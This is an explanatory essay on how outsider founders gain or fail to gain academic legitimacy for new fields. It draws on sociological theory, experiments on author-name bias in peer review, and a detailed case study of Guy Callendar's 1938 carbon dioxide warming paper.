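# Outsider founders and the academic legitimacy of new safety research fields

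## Outsider founders and what makes a research field legitimate

An outsider founder starts a line of research without a credential, a post or a record in the discipline that would normally judge it. Such founders pose the hardest problem when the research begins as a warning. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer with no university degree, began arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human life. Computer scientists were best placed to check the argument, but few had heard of him. They had to decide whether it deserved several days of study before they had studied it, so they had little to go on except who was making it.

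AI safety, the field that grew up around this and related warnings, is research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the name should cover every harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, though in practice many researchers reserve it for catastrophes.

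"Outsider" covers at least four situations. Some founders, like Yudkowsky, have no degree at all. Others have a degree in a different discipline. Theologians and philosophers did much of the early work in bioethics, and Robert Ettinger, who launched cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), taught physics. Other founders hold no post in the institutions where specialists study the subject. Guy Callendar, who argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was warming the climate, was a steam engineer who did meteorology in his spare time. Eric Drexler promoted molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom, largely from an institute he had helped set up. Finally, a founder may have the degree, the post and the publications but be ridiculed for an unrelated belief. When the atmospheric physicist James McDonald warned the US Congress in 1971 that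 supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer, politicians mocked his interest in UFOs.

A founder can have more than one of these handicaps, but they need different remedies. A founder can earn a degree, and a university can offer a post. McDonald already had a degree and a university post, so neither remedy would have helped.

### The signs of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a field as proper research. People can accept a field without agreeing with its claims. A physicist, for example, may think string theory is false and still regard it as physics. Nobody can observe acceptance directly, but it can be inferred when journals publish the work, universities create posts and courses, public agencies pay for projects, and governments appoint people from the field to expert panels.

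Acceptance also depends on the audience. In *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle*, Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza (2017) adopt the view from earlier organisation theory that legitimacy is "a relationship with an audience" rather than something a person owns. Legislators can therefore respect a field that scientists in neighbouring fields consider disreputable, or the reverse.

Donors can buy some of the signs that a field is legitimate. Luke Muehlhauser studied the early growth of several fields for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods of building an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these methods often work. This makes legitimacy harder to measure, because a professorship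 is both a tool for building a field and a sign that the field is accepted. A donor can endow a chair without persuading any sceptics. Competitive public grants, and papers in journals that the field's own members do not run, are better evidence.

Private money can also reduce the respect a field receives, even when it was meant to increase it. A recent example is the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, a programme in evolutionary biology that gives organisms and their environments a larger role in evolution than the standard gene-centred theory does. In *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025) describe how a $7.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation let the programme's leaders coordinate their research and made them far more visible. The grant also exposed them to the charge of taking money from a dubious source, because the foundation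 promotes the compatibility of science and religion and had once supported researchers who later championed intelligent design.

### Frickel and Gross on how a disputed field wins

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed that new fields rise and fall in much the same way as protest movements. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community. Resistance is part of the definition because a line of work that nobody objects to needs no movement. Movements are temporary, and either disappear or settle into a school, a subfield or a discipline.

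The theory consists of four propositions, each of which holds other things being equal:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, among them jobs, money, prestige and places to publish.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more it has of what the authors call micromobilization contexts: laboratories, conferences, retreats and departments where members can meet potential recruits.
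4. Its success depends on members framing their ideas so that they resonate with the concerns of people already in the field.

The proposition about status rests on risk. Breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, and a senior professor can take that risk more safely than most people. Senior professors also have students they can recruit and are more likely to get replies from editors.

A founder of low status therefore starts at a disadvantage on every count. They may have the complaint, but they have no posts to offer and no graduate students, and they may not know which concerns the specialists have. However, status appears only in the proposition about complaints, which deals with how movements emerge, not with whether they succeed. The theory also doesn't require founders to personally supply what they lack. A sponsor, meaning someone of high standing in the adjacent field who publicly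 adopts the claim, can supply the status. A rich donor can supply the jobs, and a researcher trained in the discipline can restate the argument in its form and vocabulary. If Frickel and Gross are right, an outsider's field should gain acceptance at about the time that insiders take it up, and stall where the founder remains its only public representative.

Restatement matters more than it may seem. Cattani and colleagues point out that persuading an institution requires skilful use of its vocabulary, and that a "non-certified" outsider, someone with no formal credential for their expertise, is unfamiliar with that vocabulary. Ignorance of the field's assumptions can help such a person see a new solution, but it also makes that solution hard to get accepted. They call this the outsider puzzle. Their answer combines the outsider's own efforts, the existence of several audiences that differ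 in how receptive they are, and an outside shock that unsettles the field.

Their example is John Harrison, a self-taught craftsman from Lincolnshire. In 1714, a few years after a navigational error had wrecked a British squadron off the Isles of Scilly and drowned some 2,000 men, Parliament offered large rewards for a way of finding longitude at sea. The astronomers favoured a method based on the moon, while Harrison spent about fifty years working on a clock. The board that judged the entries included politicians and senior naval officers as well as astronomers, so the discipline Harrison was challenging did not decide alone. Cattani and colleagues offer the story as an illustration, not a test. It also makes the prospects of outsiders who bring warnings look better than they are, because a clock can be tested on a voyage, but a prediction of a disaster decades away has no comparable test.

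High status does not guarantee a welcome. The 14 supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis whom Veigl and colleagues formally interviewed were all tenured professors. Their standing helped to get their ideas debated in *Nature* in 2014 and discussed at a joint meeting of the Royal Society and the British Academy in 2016. But opponents reportedly wrote to the Royal Society that it might as well let advocates of homeopathy organise a meeting.

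There are reasons not to lean on the theory too hard. Frickel and Gross built it up from existing case histories, and the philosophy blog post Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) makes the fair criticism that the result is mostly a list of favourable conditions, with little about how any of them produces its effect in a particular episode. Frickel wants more comparative work too. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said that single case studies reveal relatively little about the wider forces that make movements succeed or fail. (At the time Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation founded around Yudkowsky, and so had a practical interest in the answer.)

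### Boundary-work

Frickel and Gross describe what a movement needs, and earlier work by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn describes what its opponents do. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people routinely separate science from non-science without the criterion philosophers have long looked for. He gives the examples of schools teaching chemistry but not alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funding physicists but not psychics, and editors rejecting manuscripts as unscientific. He calls it boundary-work when scientists attribute chosen characteristics to science in order to mark some other activity as non-science. They do this to expand into territory that another profession claims, to keep authority and resources for themselves by labelling rivals "pseudo" or "amateur", and to protect their independence by blaming people outside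 science for harmful uses of their work.

The chosen characteristics depend on the rival. John Tyndall, the Victorian physicist who showed that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, campaigned for public support of science. He described science as empirical and useful when competing with the clergy, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when competing with engineers, whose usefulness was already clear. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science is all of these things. The boundary between science and engineering also worked against Tyndall. As scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouse lighting from 1866 to 1882, he urged more fundamental research, but the Board preferred its engineers' advice, and he resigned in protest.

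Gieryn's account of phrenology comes closest to the situation of an outsider founder. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties, and that the bumps of the skull reveal the size of these organs. The theory came from a qualified anatomist, Franz Joseph Gall, but its most vocal champion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh was George Combe, a lawyer. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that Combe had a quasi-religious mission, that the theory was too vague to refute, and that Combe bypassed experts to appeal to the public. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly. He told audiences to observe nature for themselves and compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and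 Newton.

Combe failed to win academic recognition for phrenology. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of Logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed debate on the subject, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Meanwhile, physiological psychologists adopted some of Gall's ideas without accepting Combe as a peer.

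### Recruitment, funding and uptake

Combe's story shows why "accepted" or "rejected" is too crude a verdict. A founder's reputation can affect three outcomes, which don't always occur together.

Recruitment is whether people join the field, especially people with training and prospects in the adjacent field. A movement may attract thousands of enthusiasts but no anatomists. Funding is who pays and on what terms. A wealthy admirer and a national research council may give the same sum, but usually only the council will have consulted other scientists first. Uptake is the use of the argument by researchers or officials who did not originally hold it, whether or not they credit its origin. Phrenology had some uptake in psychology while its champion was still shut out. Uptake without personal acceptance is a defeat for a founder who wants a career, but it may be most of what matters to one who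 mainly wants people to act on a warning.

### Whether reputation did the work

Combe was also wrong, and this is the main obstacle to learning from histories like that of phrenology. Hamilton ran experiments on Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists had professional reasons to keep Combe out, as Gieryn shows, but they also had good scientific reasons, and a historian cannot tell from the exclusion alone which reasons counted.

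The same confusion of reputation with truth affects every field that an outsider starts. If the field fails, specialists may have dismissed the founder, or they may have examined the claims and found them false. The sociological theory doesn't help distinguish these cases, because Frickel and Gross deliberately treat the acceptance of an idea as the outcome of a social process, not as an effect of the idea being true. Frickel told Muehlhauser that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science, and that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" without organised support. That may be so, but anyone using a model that leaves out truth will credit organisation with successes that the evidence would have brought about anyway.

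Two things make the problem worse. First, reputation is evidence, though weak, of whether an author is right. Someone who has never studied a subject is more likely to be wrong about it than someone who has, so a busy expert who skips an unqualified author's paper may be acting sensibly even if the paper is right. Second, people revise their opinion of a founder to match the field's success or failure, so only opinions recorded before the outcome was clear can count as a cause of it.

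Experiments that show reviewers the same paper under different authors' names avoid the difficulty by holding the claim fixed. Historical episodes rarely allow such a clean comparison, but some come close. The most informative are those in which people of different standing made nearly the same claim, or the claim stayed the same while its sponsors changed. The timing of acceptance also helps. If a claim was accepted after a new measurement, the measurement is the more likely explanation, whereas reputation is more likely if acceptance followed the arrival of a respected advocate with no new data.

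### The outsiders nobody remembers

The literature on outsiders suffers from survivorship bias because it focuses on people like Harrison, who were proved right. Outsiders whose claims came to nothing mostly left no journal, institute or archive, so no historian has written about them. Combe could compare himself to Galileo because everyone had heard of Galileo. Anyone who reasons from the remembered cases will overestimate how often unqualified people are right.

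Frickel and Gross tried to reduce the bias by including movements that failed, but a movement has to be fairly large before anyone records its failure. Muehlhauser acknowledges that he chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research and partly because helpful sources existed. Carbon dioxide warming, cryonics, bioethics, ozone depletion, molecular nanotechnology and AI safety are a similarly biased selection, since even the least successful of them produced books, organisations and decades of argument. Their histories can help explain how a founder's reputation affects a field once it has become visible. An expert cannot use them to estimate how often a stranger's warning turns out to be right, because nobody kept a list of the warnings that came to nothing.

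## Studies of how an author's standing affects judgement of the work

Lord Rayleigh, the British physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1904, once submitted a paper that reached a committee without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. The sociologist Robert Merton used the story in a 1968 article on what he called the Matthew effect, the tendency of eminent scientists to get too much credit and unknown scientists too little. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) describe their study, *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, as a large-scale repeat of the Rayleigh episode. Several other teams have changed or hidden the name on a piece of work and measured the effect.

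### One manuscript under two names

The clearest measurement comes from a finance journal. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, asked thousands of researchers to review one unpublished manuscript by two authors at the same American university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate, had 42. Reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. They could not look up who wrote the paper because nobody had posted it online.

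Of the 3,299 researchers in the analysis, 534 sent in a report. The main comparison uses the 313 whose invitations named no author, so that the name could not influence who agreed to review. Of these reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Inoua's name, 48% when it carried no name and 23% when it carried Smith's. Acceptance or minor revisions were recommended by 10% of those who saw Inoua's name and 59% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the same information as newer and the same conclusions as better supported.

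These figures give a rough idea of how much an author's name affects the outcome of a whole round of review. Suppose a journal sends the paper to three reviewers, whose verdicts on it are statistically independent, and rejects it if any of them recommends rejection. If a share *r* of reviewers recommends rejection, the paper survives with probability (1 − *r*)³. The last column is for a journal that tolerates one recommendation to reject.

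| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Chance that none of three does | Chance that at most one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 4.2% | 27.7% |
| None | 48.2% | 13.9% | 52.7% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 46.5% | 87.0% |

Under the strict rule, the paper is about eleven times as likely to survive with Smith's name on it as with Inoua's. That ratio depends heavily on the reviewers judging independently. Three reviewers chosen by the same editor may share tastes and training. If they always agreed, the paper's chances would be 77% with Smith's name and 35% with Inoua's, a ratio of little more than two.

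The ratio also falls when the invitation names the author. In two further groups, researchers knew the name before agreeing to review. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were milder, recommending rejection 52% of the time, against 19% for Smith's. Under the strict rule, the paper's chance of survival is then 11% with Inoua's name and 54% with Smith's, roughly a fivefold difference. The 52% rejection rate is not significantly higher than the 48% for the anonymous manuscript, so the study gives stronger evidence that fame helps than that obscurity hurts. This suggests that an unknown founder may gain more from a famous sponsor than from hiding their own name.

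The study by Huber and colleagues covered one paper in one discipline, and its reviewers knew they were taking part in research on peer review. The researchers also point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial bias could account for part of the gap. The study is also limited as evidence about outsider founders, because Inoua was a junior insider. He had a university research post and had written the paper with a Nobel laureate, and an amateur might do worse.

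### Experiments at conferences and journals

Effects are smaller in studies of many papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, ran an experiment at a selective computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly assigned reviewers to a single-blind group, who saw authors' names and affiliations, or a double-blind group, who did not. Every paper was given two reviewers from each group, and 500 papers stayed in the experiment to the end.

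The analysis estimated the odds that a single-blind reviewer would score a paper positively, given the scores it received from the double-blind reviewers. A famous author multiplied those odds by 1.63, an author from a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. "Famous" meant having at least three papers at earlier meetings of this conference and at least 100 publications overall. With a famous author, a paper's chance of a positive score would rise from 50% to 62%, though the confidence interval for the odds multiplier is wide, from about 1.05 to 2.5.

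Some of this may not be bias. The study measured quality by the double-blind reviewers' scores, but the scores of two such reviewers on the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, a measure that noisy will miss some of the difference, and that part will look like an effect of the name. When reviewers bid for papers, those who could see names bid for fewer (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and were more likely to choose papers from top companies and universities, so the two groups did not review under quite the same conditions. The experiment ended before the committee discussed the papers, so it does not show how many final decisions would have changed.

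Earlier experiments give a mixed picture. Tomkins and colleagues' longer account, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), summarises several:

- Okike and colleagues sent a fabricated paper to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal, with two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. The 119 who completed a review were significantly more favourable if they could see the names.
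- Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from invented, obscure institutions. Three were recognised. Reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method.
- Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the highest and lowest-ranked institutions fared about the same under either system. Those at middling institutions, and those outside academia, did better when reviewers knew who they were.

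The famous Peters and Ceci study lacks a comparison group. Nobody resubmitted the papers under the original authors' names, and peer review is erratic enough that some would have been rejected anyway. When a leading machine learning conference put some submissions through two parallel committees, the results implied that only 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a second selection. Blank's result suggests that visible names do not hurt every kind of outsider, though economists outside universities often work for central banks and governments, which have plenty of standing of their own.

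An institution's name alone seems to have little effect on how reviewers judge work. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. The reviewers judged only abstracts and saw no name as famous as Smith's.

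More recent work disagrees on whether hiding authors' names makes peer review fairer. The British Ecological Society ran a three-year randomised trial and concluded that hiding names reduces bias (*Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*). A large field study led by Tim Pleskac of Indiana University compared review with and without authors' names on submissions to an academic conference. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes the answer as more complicated than many people expect. Such disagreement is normal in this literature. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that journals usually forbid authors to submit a paper in two places at once, so controlled experiments are few and often cover a single journal or conference.

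The evidence on newcomers is observational. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and finds that people new to a conference publish less there if reviewers can see authors' names, after controlling for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own reviewing system, and those that hide names may also welcome newcomers in other ways.

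### Names and the supply of attention

In all these experiments, someone had already agreed to read the paper, or at least the abstract. A founder without standing often struggles to get anyone to read their work in the first place.

Simcoe and Waguespack studied this using drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the organization announces each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, overworked clerks often shortened the list of authors in the announcement to "et al." Readers could still find the full list on the draft's front page.

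The two researchers used service as chair of a working group, a position roughly like that of a journal editor, as a mark of high status. Clerks used "et al." most in the rush before meetings, when authors may have submitted hastier work, so simply comparing drafts with and without it could have been misleading. The researchers therefore measured how much more the chance of publication fell when "et al." hid a chair's name than when it hid another author's.

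Among 3,719 drafts submitted by individuals, a visible chair's name was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in the chance of publication, from a base of 5.5%. Hiding the name removed 6.6 of those points, so the name in the email accounted for an estimated two-thirds of the advantage of having a chair as an author. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011), gives a figure of up to three-quarters. The estimate depends on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair. It also can't separate the effect of a chair's rank from that of other things a familiar name brings to mind, such as a record of good drafts.

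The effect of a chair's name seems to come from attention. Drafts with a visible chair's name came up on more of the organisation's mailing lists, which gave their authors more chances to find and fix problems. Working groups had taken on, and in many cases effectively commissioned, a separate set of 1,326 drafts. These would have been read properly whoever wrote them, and hiding a chair's name made no difference.

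### When deferring to credentials is rational

The task force received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, which was more than any engineer with a job could study. Simcoe and Waguespack note that when quality is hard to measure and correlated with standing, choosing by standing is a reasonable way to save effort, though unfair to some people. University hiring committees do the same when they shortlist candidates partly by where they trained.

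To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose 30% of surprising claims by specialists are right but only 1% of those by unqualified strangers. A reader's quick check passes 80% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. If a specialist's claim passes, the probability that it is right is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. For a stranger's claim, it is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. A reader who applies the same check to both claims therefore still has good reason to believe the specialist's and doubt the stranger's.

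If the quick look is replaced with a thorough check that passes only one wrong claim in a thousand, the stranger's claim has an 89% probability of being right if it passes, and the specialist's more than 99%. Standing therefore matters much less when checking is thorough than when it is weak. The standards drafts fit this pattern, since authors' names made a difference to drafts that might go unread but not to those that were read carefully.

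Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that authors' names gave engineers at the task force real information about quality. If the engineers had favoured chairs regardless of quality, the chairs' published documents should have turned out worse than the rest. Later task force documents cited the chairs' work more often than other people's, though members may cite prominent colleagues out of deference. Patent authors have less reason to defer, and their citations showed no clear difference. Citations in academic articles were inconclusive, though one version of the analysis pointed to favouritism.

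This defence works better for deciding what to read than for judging a paper afterwards. Huber's reviewers were published finance researchers who had the whole manuscript, yet the rejection rate was 43 percentage points lower under Smith's name than under Inoua's. Some deference is still reasonable when judging a paper, because a reviewer can't verify every step of a model. But the name also affected the reviewers' opinion of whether the figures were appropriate, which anyone can judge by looking.

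Also, if everyone defers to standing and skips papers by strangers, nobody finds out how many of those papers were right, and the 1% in the example remains a guess. Even an unlikely warning may be worth investigating, since a 4% chance that a warning of catastrophe is right might easily justify a week of an expert's time. But anyone can claim that the stakes are enormous, so an expert who responds to the size of the claimed disaster will soon have a long backlog of strangers' papers.

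### What eminent scientists keep out

Standing also affects who tries to enter a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

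After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. The rise grew over time, and after five years it offset the co-authors' decline. Much of the new work came from scientists in other fields, who drew on a different literature and produced a disproportionate number of highly cited papers.

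Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep newcomers out. The prospect of challenging an eminent figure seems to have been enough to deter them. But fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

These newcomers were working scientists changing topic, so the study is better evidence about outsiders to a subfield than about amateurs. The paper also warns against applying its results to other sciences, where collaboration works differently. Still, an outsider founder who comes to dominate a small new field might then deter newcomers, as the biomedical stars did.

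### Contests that outsiders can win

Distance from a discipline is sometimes an advantage. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, analysed 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted the problems through InnoCentive, a firm that runs prize contests, and judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. More than 12,000 scientists showed interest. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret this as a second advantage of being on the margins, since women have often been outside the scientific establishment's inner circle.

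Their explanation is that people from another discipline represent a problem differently and try different methods on it. One company had long been stuck on what its staff thought was a chemistry problem, until a physicist solved it using electromagnetism.

However, the companies had already tried their own experts, so the sample consists of problems on which the usual approach had failed, and it is no reason to prefer a physicist for chemistry in general. The solvers were also scientists who had volunteered, presumably because they thought they had something to offer. Each contest had a clear criterion of success, so a company could test a solution without judging the person behind it.

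John Harrison, the self-taught clockmaker who entered the competition to find longitude at sea, had a similar advantage. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, had asserted that only an astronomical method could work. The board would have had little reason to consider a clock if it had relied on his opinion. But Parliament had offered up to £20,000, depending on whether a method was accurate to within one degree of longitude, two-thirds of a degree or half a degree, so a clock that met a threshold would qualify whatever Newton thought. Harrison was also an outsider within his own trade, because his design differed from those of the leading clockmakers.

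The numerical target also suited the mixed audience that Cattani and colleagues emphasise, because politicians and naval officers could judge by it without understanding the mechanism. Someone who warns about the distant future can sometimes create a partial target, if the claim allows them to derive a nearer prediction that others can measure.

### From single papers to whole fields

The experiments on names hold the text fixed, but over ten or twenty years a field's arguments gain new authors, better evidence and versions written for specialists. A bad first impression could then fade, because later readers judge later papers. It could instead grow, if a poor reception leads to less discussion and so to weaker second drafts, which confirm the first impression. The standards drafts suggest that this second process is possible, but no experiment has followed it across a whole discipline.

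The kind of reputation also differs. Studies have compared famous authors with obscure ones and prestigious employers with modest ones, but none of them put the name of someone reviewers already considered a crank on a sound paper. Readers have no information about an unknown author, but they have a reason to stop reading one who is known for something ridiculous, and that reputation may also harm colleagues who had nothing to do with it.

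Huber's reviewers also risked almost nothing, because their reports were anonymous and a favourable opinion of an unknown author's paper could not embarrass them. A graduate student who joins a disreputable field, however, has to put it on a CV, and a professor who supports the field has to defend it to colleagues. Both might think the founder's argument is good and still stay away because they expect others to think less of them. A founder's reputation could therefore harm recruitment more than it harms the judgement of any single paper, and experiments on peer review would not detect the effect on recruitment.

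## Guy Callendar and carbon dioxide warming, 1938 to 1964

Guy Callendar researched climate at home in his spare time, from the 1930s until his death in 1964. He studied steam for a living. After earning a certificate in mechanics and mathematics in 1922, he went to work for his father, a professor of physics at Imperial College London, measuring how steam behaves at high temperatures and pressures. British engineers used the results to design steam plants for more than thirty years. In the biography *The Callendar Effect*, Fleming (2007) ranks Callendar among Britain's leading steam engineers. But Callendar was an amateur in meteorology and never held an academic appointment.

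Callendar took up a theory that had few supporters left. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. Four years later another Swedish scientist, Knut Ångström, reported an experiment that seemed to refute this. His assistant passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide, and removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much got through. Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the infrared radiation it could. Water vapour, which is far more plentiful, also seemed to absorb the same wavelengths. In 1929 the British meteorologist George Simpson wrote that experts generally agreed that carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on climate, as Fleming recounts in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*.

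### The reasoning of the 1938 paper

Callendar presented his case to the Royal Meteorological Society in London in February 1938, and the society's journal published it in April. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that people had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century by burning fuel. He compared this with old measurements of the air, keeping only those he thought came from clean sites, and concluded that about three-quarters of the gas had stayed in the air. Anderson, Hawkins and Jones (2016), in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, report that he put the rise in concentration at 6% between 1880 and 1935. Some historians say 10%, but the tonnage fits the lower figure better. Three-quarters of 150,000 million tons is about 14 parts per million, or 5% of the 290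 parts per million Callendar took as the nineteenth-century level.

He then calculated the effect of the extra gas. The air absorbs heat rising from the ground and sends some of it back down as what Callendar called "sky radiation". To calculate how much this radiation would increase, he divided the atmosphere into layers, each with its own temperature, water vapour and carbon dioxide, and used laboratory measurements of how strongly the two gases absorb heat. The layers were an improvement on Ångström's tube, which had represented the atmosphere as a single slab. Callendar understood that extra carbon dioxide raises the height at which the crucial absorption takes place, so it can warm the ground even if the lower air already absorbs all the heat it can.

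From this he calculated that carbon dioxide was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. Anderson and colleagues fitted a formula to his graph of the results, where *C* is the concentration in parts per million and Δ*T* is the change in temperature in degrees Celsius:

Δ*T* = 2.28 ln(*C*/100) − 2.50

Because of the logarithm, the warming depends only on the ratio of the new concentration to the old. A 6% rise gives 2.28 × ln(1.06), or about 0.13°C. Doubling the concentration gives 1.6°C, though historians usually quote Callendar's estimate as 2°C.

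Finally, he compared his calculation with temperature records from about 200 stations. The records showed that the world had warmed by an average of 0.005°C a year for fifty years, or 0.25°C in all, so carbon dioxide could account for roughly half of the warming. He also compared city and country stations and found no sign that growing cities had caused the rise. Popular accounts sometimes give his result as 0.003°C a year, which is the warming he calculated from carbon dioxide, and sometimes as 0.005°C a year, which is the warming he found in the records.

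Callendar thought warming would help farmers in the north and delay the return of the "deadly glaciers", and he did not present his work as a warning.

Later work has largely supported Callendar's measurements. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared his worldwide temperatures, which they say came from 147 stations, with a modern reconstruction that uses more than 2,000 stations by 1935. The two series have a correlation of 0.81. His carbon dioxide figures were also very close to those later obtained from old air trapped in ice, according to Archer (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*. His forecast was less accurate. He expected about 0.16°C of warming by the end of the century, well below the actual figure of about 0.6°C, largely because he assumed that people would go on burning fuel at the same rate. When Anderson and colleagues put the real concentrations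 into the formula, with allowance for other gases and for smoke and dust, it gave 0.52°C.

But Callendar was probably wrong to think he had already detected warming caused by burning fuel. According to Archer, human influence first stood out from natural variation in the 1970s. The historian Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), attributes most of the warming up to 1940 to natural causes. A meteorologist who told Callendar in 1938 that he had not proved his case was therefore right, even if wrong about the theory.

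### What the meteorologists objected to

The journal printed the meeting's discussion after the paper. Simpson, then director of Britain's Meteorological Office, made the most serious objection to the physics, which was that Callendar had calculated only how heat moves by radiation and had ignored convection, in which warm air rises and carries heat upward. This was a real fault, and calculations of the greenhouse effect continued to have it for another quarter of a century. Callendar conceded that a warmer world might have more cloud, which would reflect sunlight, and that nobody could yet calculate the effect.

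Another speaker asked how carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things. Callendar replied that his notes on this were eight times as long as the rest of the paper, so he had no room for them. Archer suggests he should have cut something else. The omission weakened his case because the oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, and most experts assumed the oceans would absorb whatever people added. As late as 1955 the chemist Kurt Buch called ocean absorption the main objection to Callendar's claims.

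The meteorologists also doubted the data. Nineteenth-century chemists had found that carbon dioxide readings rose near a flock of sheep and fell in London on a bank holiday, so a difference of a few per cent between 1880 and 1935 might mean very little. Simpson called the match between rising carbon dioxide and rising temperature "rather a coincidence", according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*.

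Nautilus adds that Simpson alluded to Callendar's lack of expertise, and Weart (1997), in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, writes that most meteorologists dismissed the paper with "a few condescending remarks". Simpson had grounds for confidence because he had done landmark work on how water vapour absorbs radiation. But he also had a position to defend, since he had declared the carbon dioxide theory dead nine years earlier. Callendar's amateur status may have made him easier to dismiss, but the objections to his physics and data would also have applied to a professor's work.

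### Whether they dismissed him as an amateur

Popular accounts emphasize the snub more. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) describes a firestorm over a meddling outsider, and an article in Physics World reports that meteorologists dismissed Callendar as a non-expert. The history blog All Our Yesterdays, by contrast, describes the response at the meeting as general indifference, which fits better with a discussion made up largely of technical questions.

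The society took Callendar seriously. Its journal published his paper and several more, including one on infrared absorption in 1941 and a larger set of temperature records in 1961. He became a Fellow of the society and served on its council. Fleming's *Callendar, Guy Stewart* reports that leading meteorologists gave his infrared papers rave reviews, and textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned his climate studies. Anatomists gave no comparable recognition to George Combe, the lawyer who championed phrenology in Edinburgh. Callendar's family and profession probably helped. He was the son of a famous physicist and had already published on steam with an Oxford scientist in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, so he knew how to write for a learned journal.

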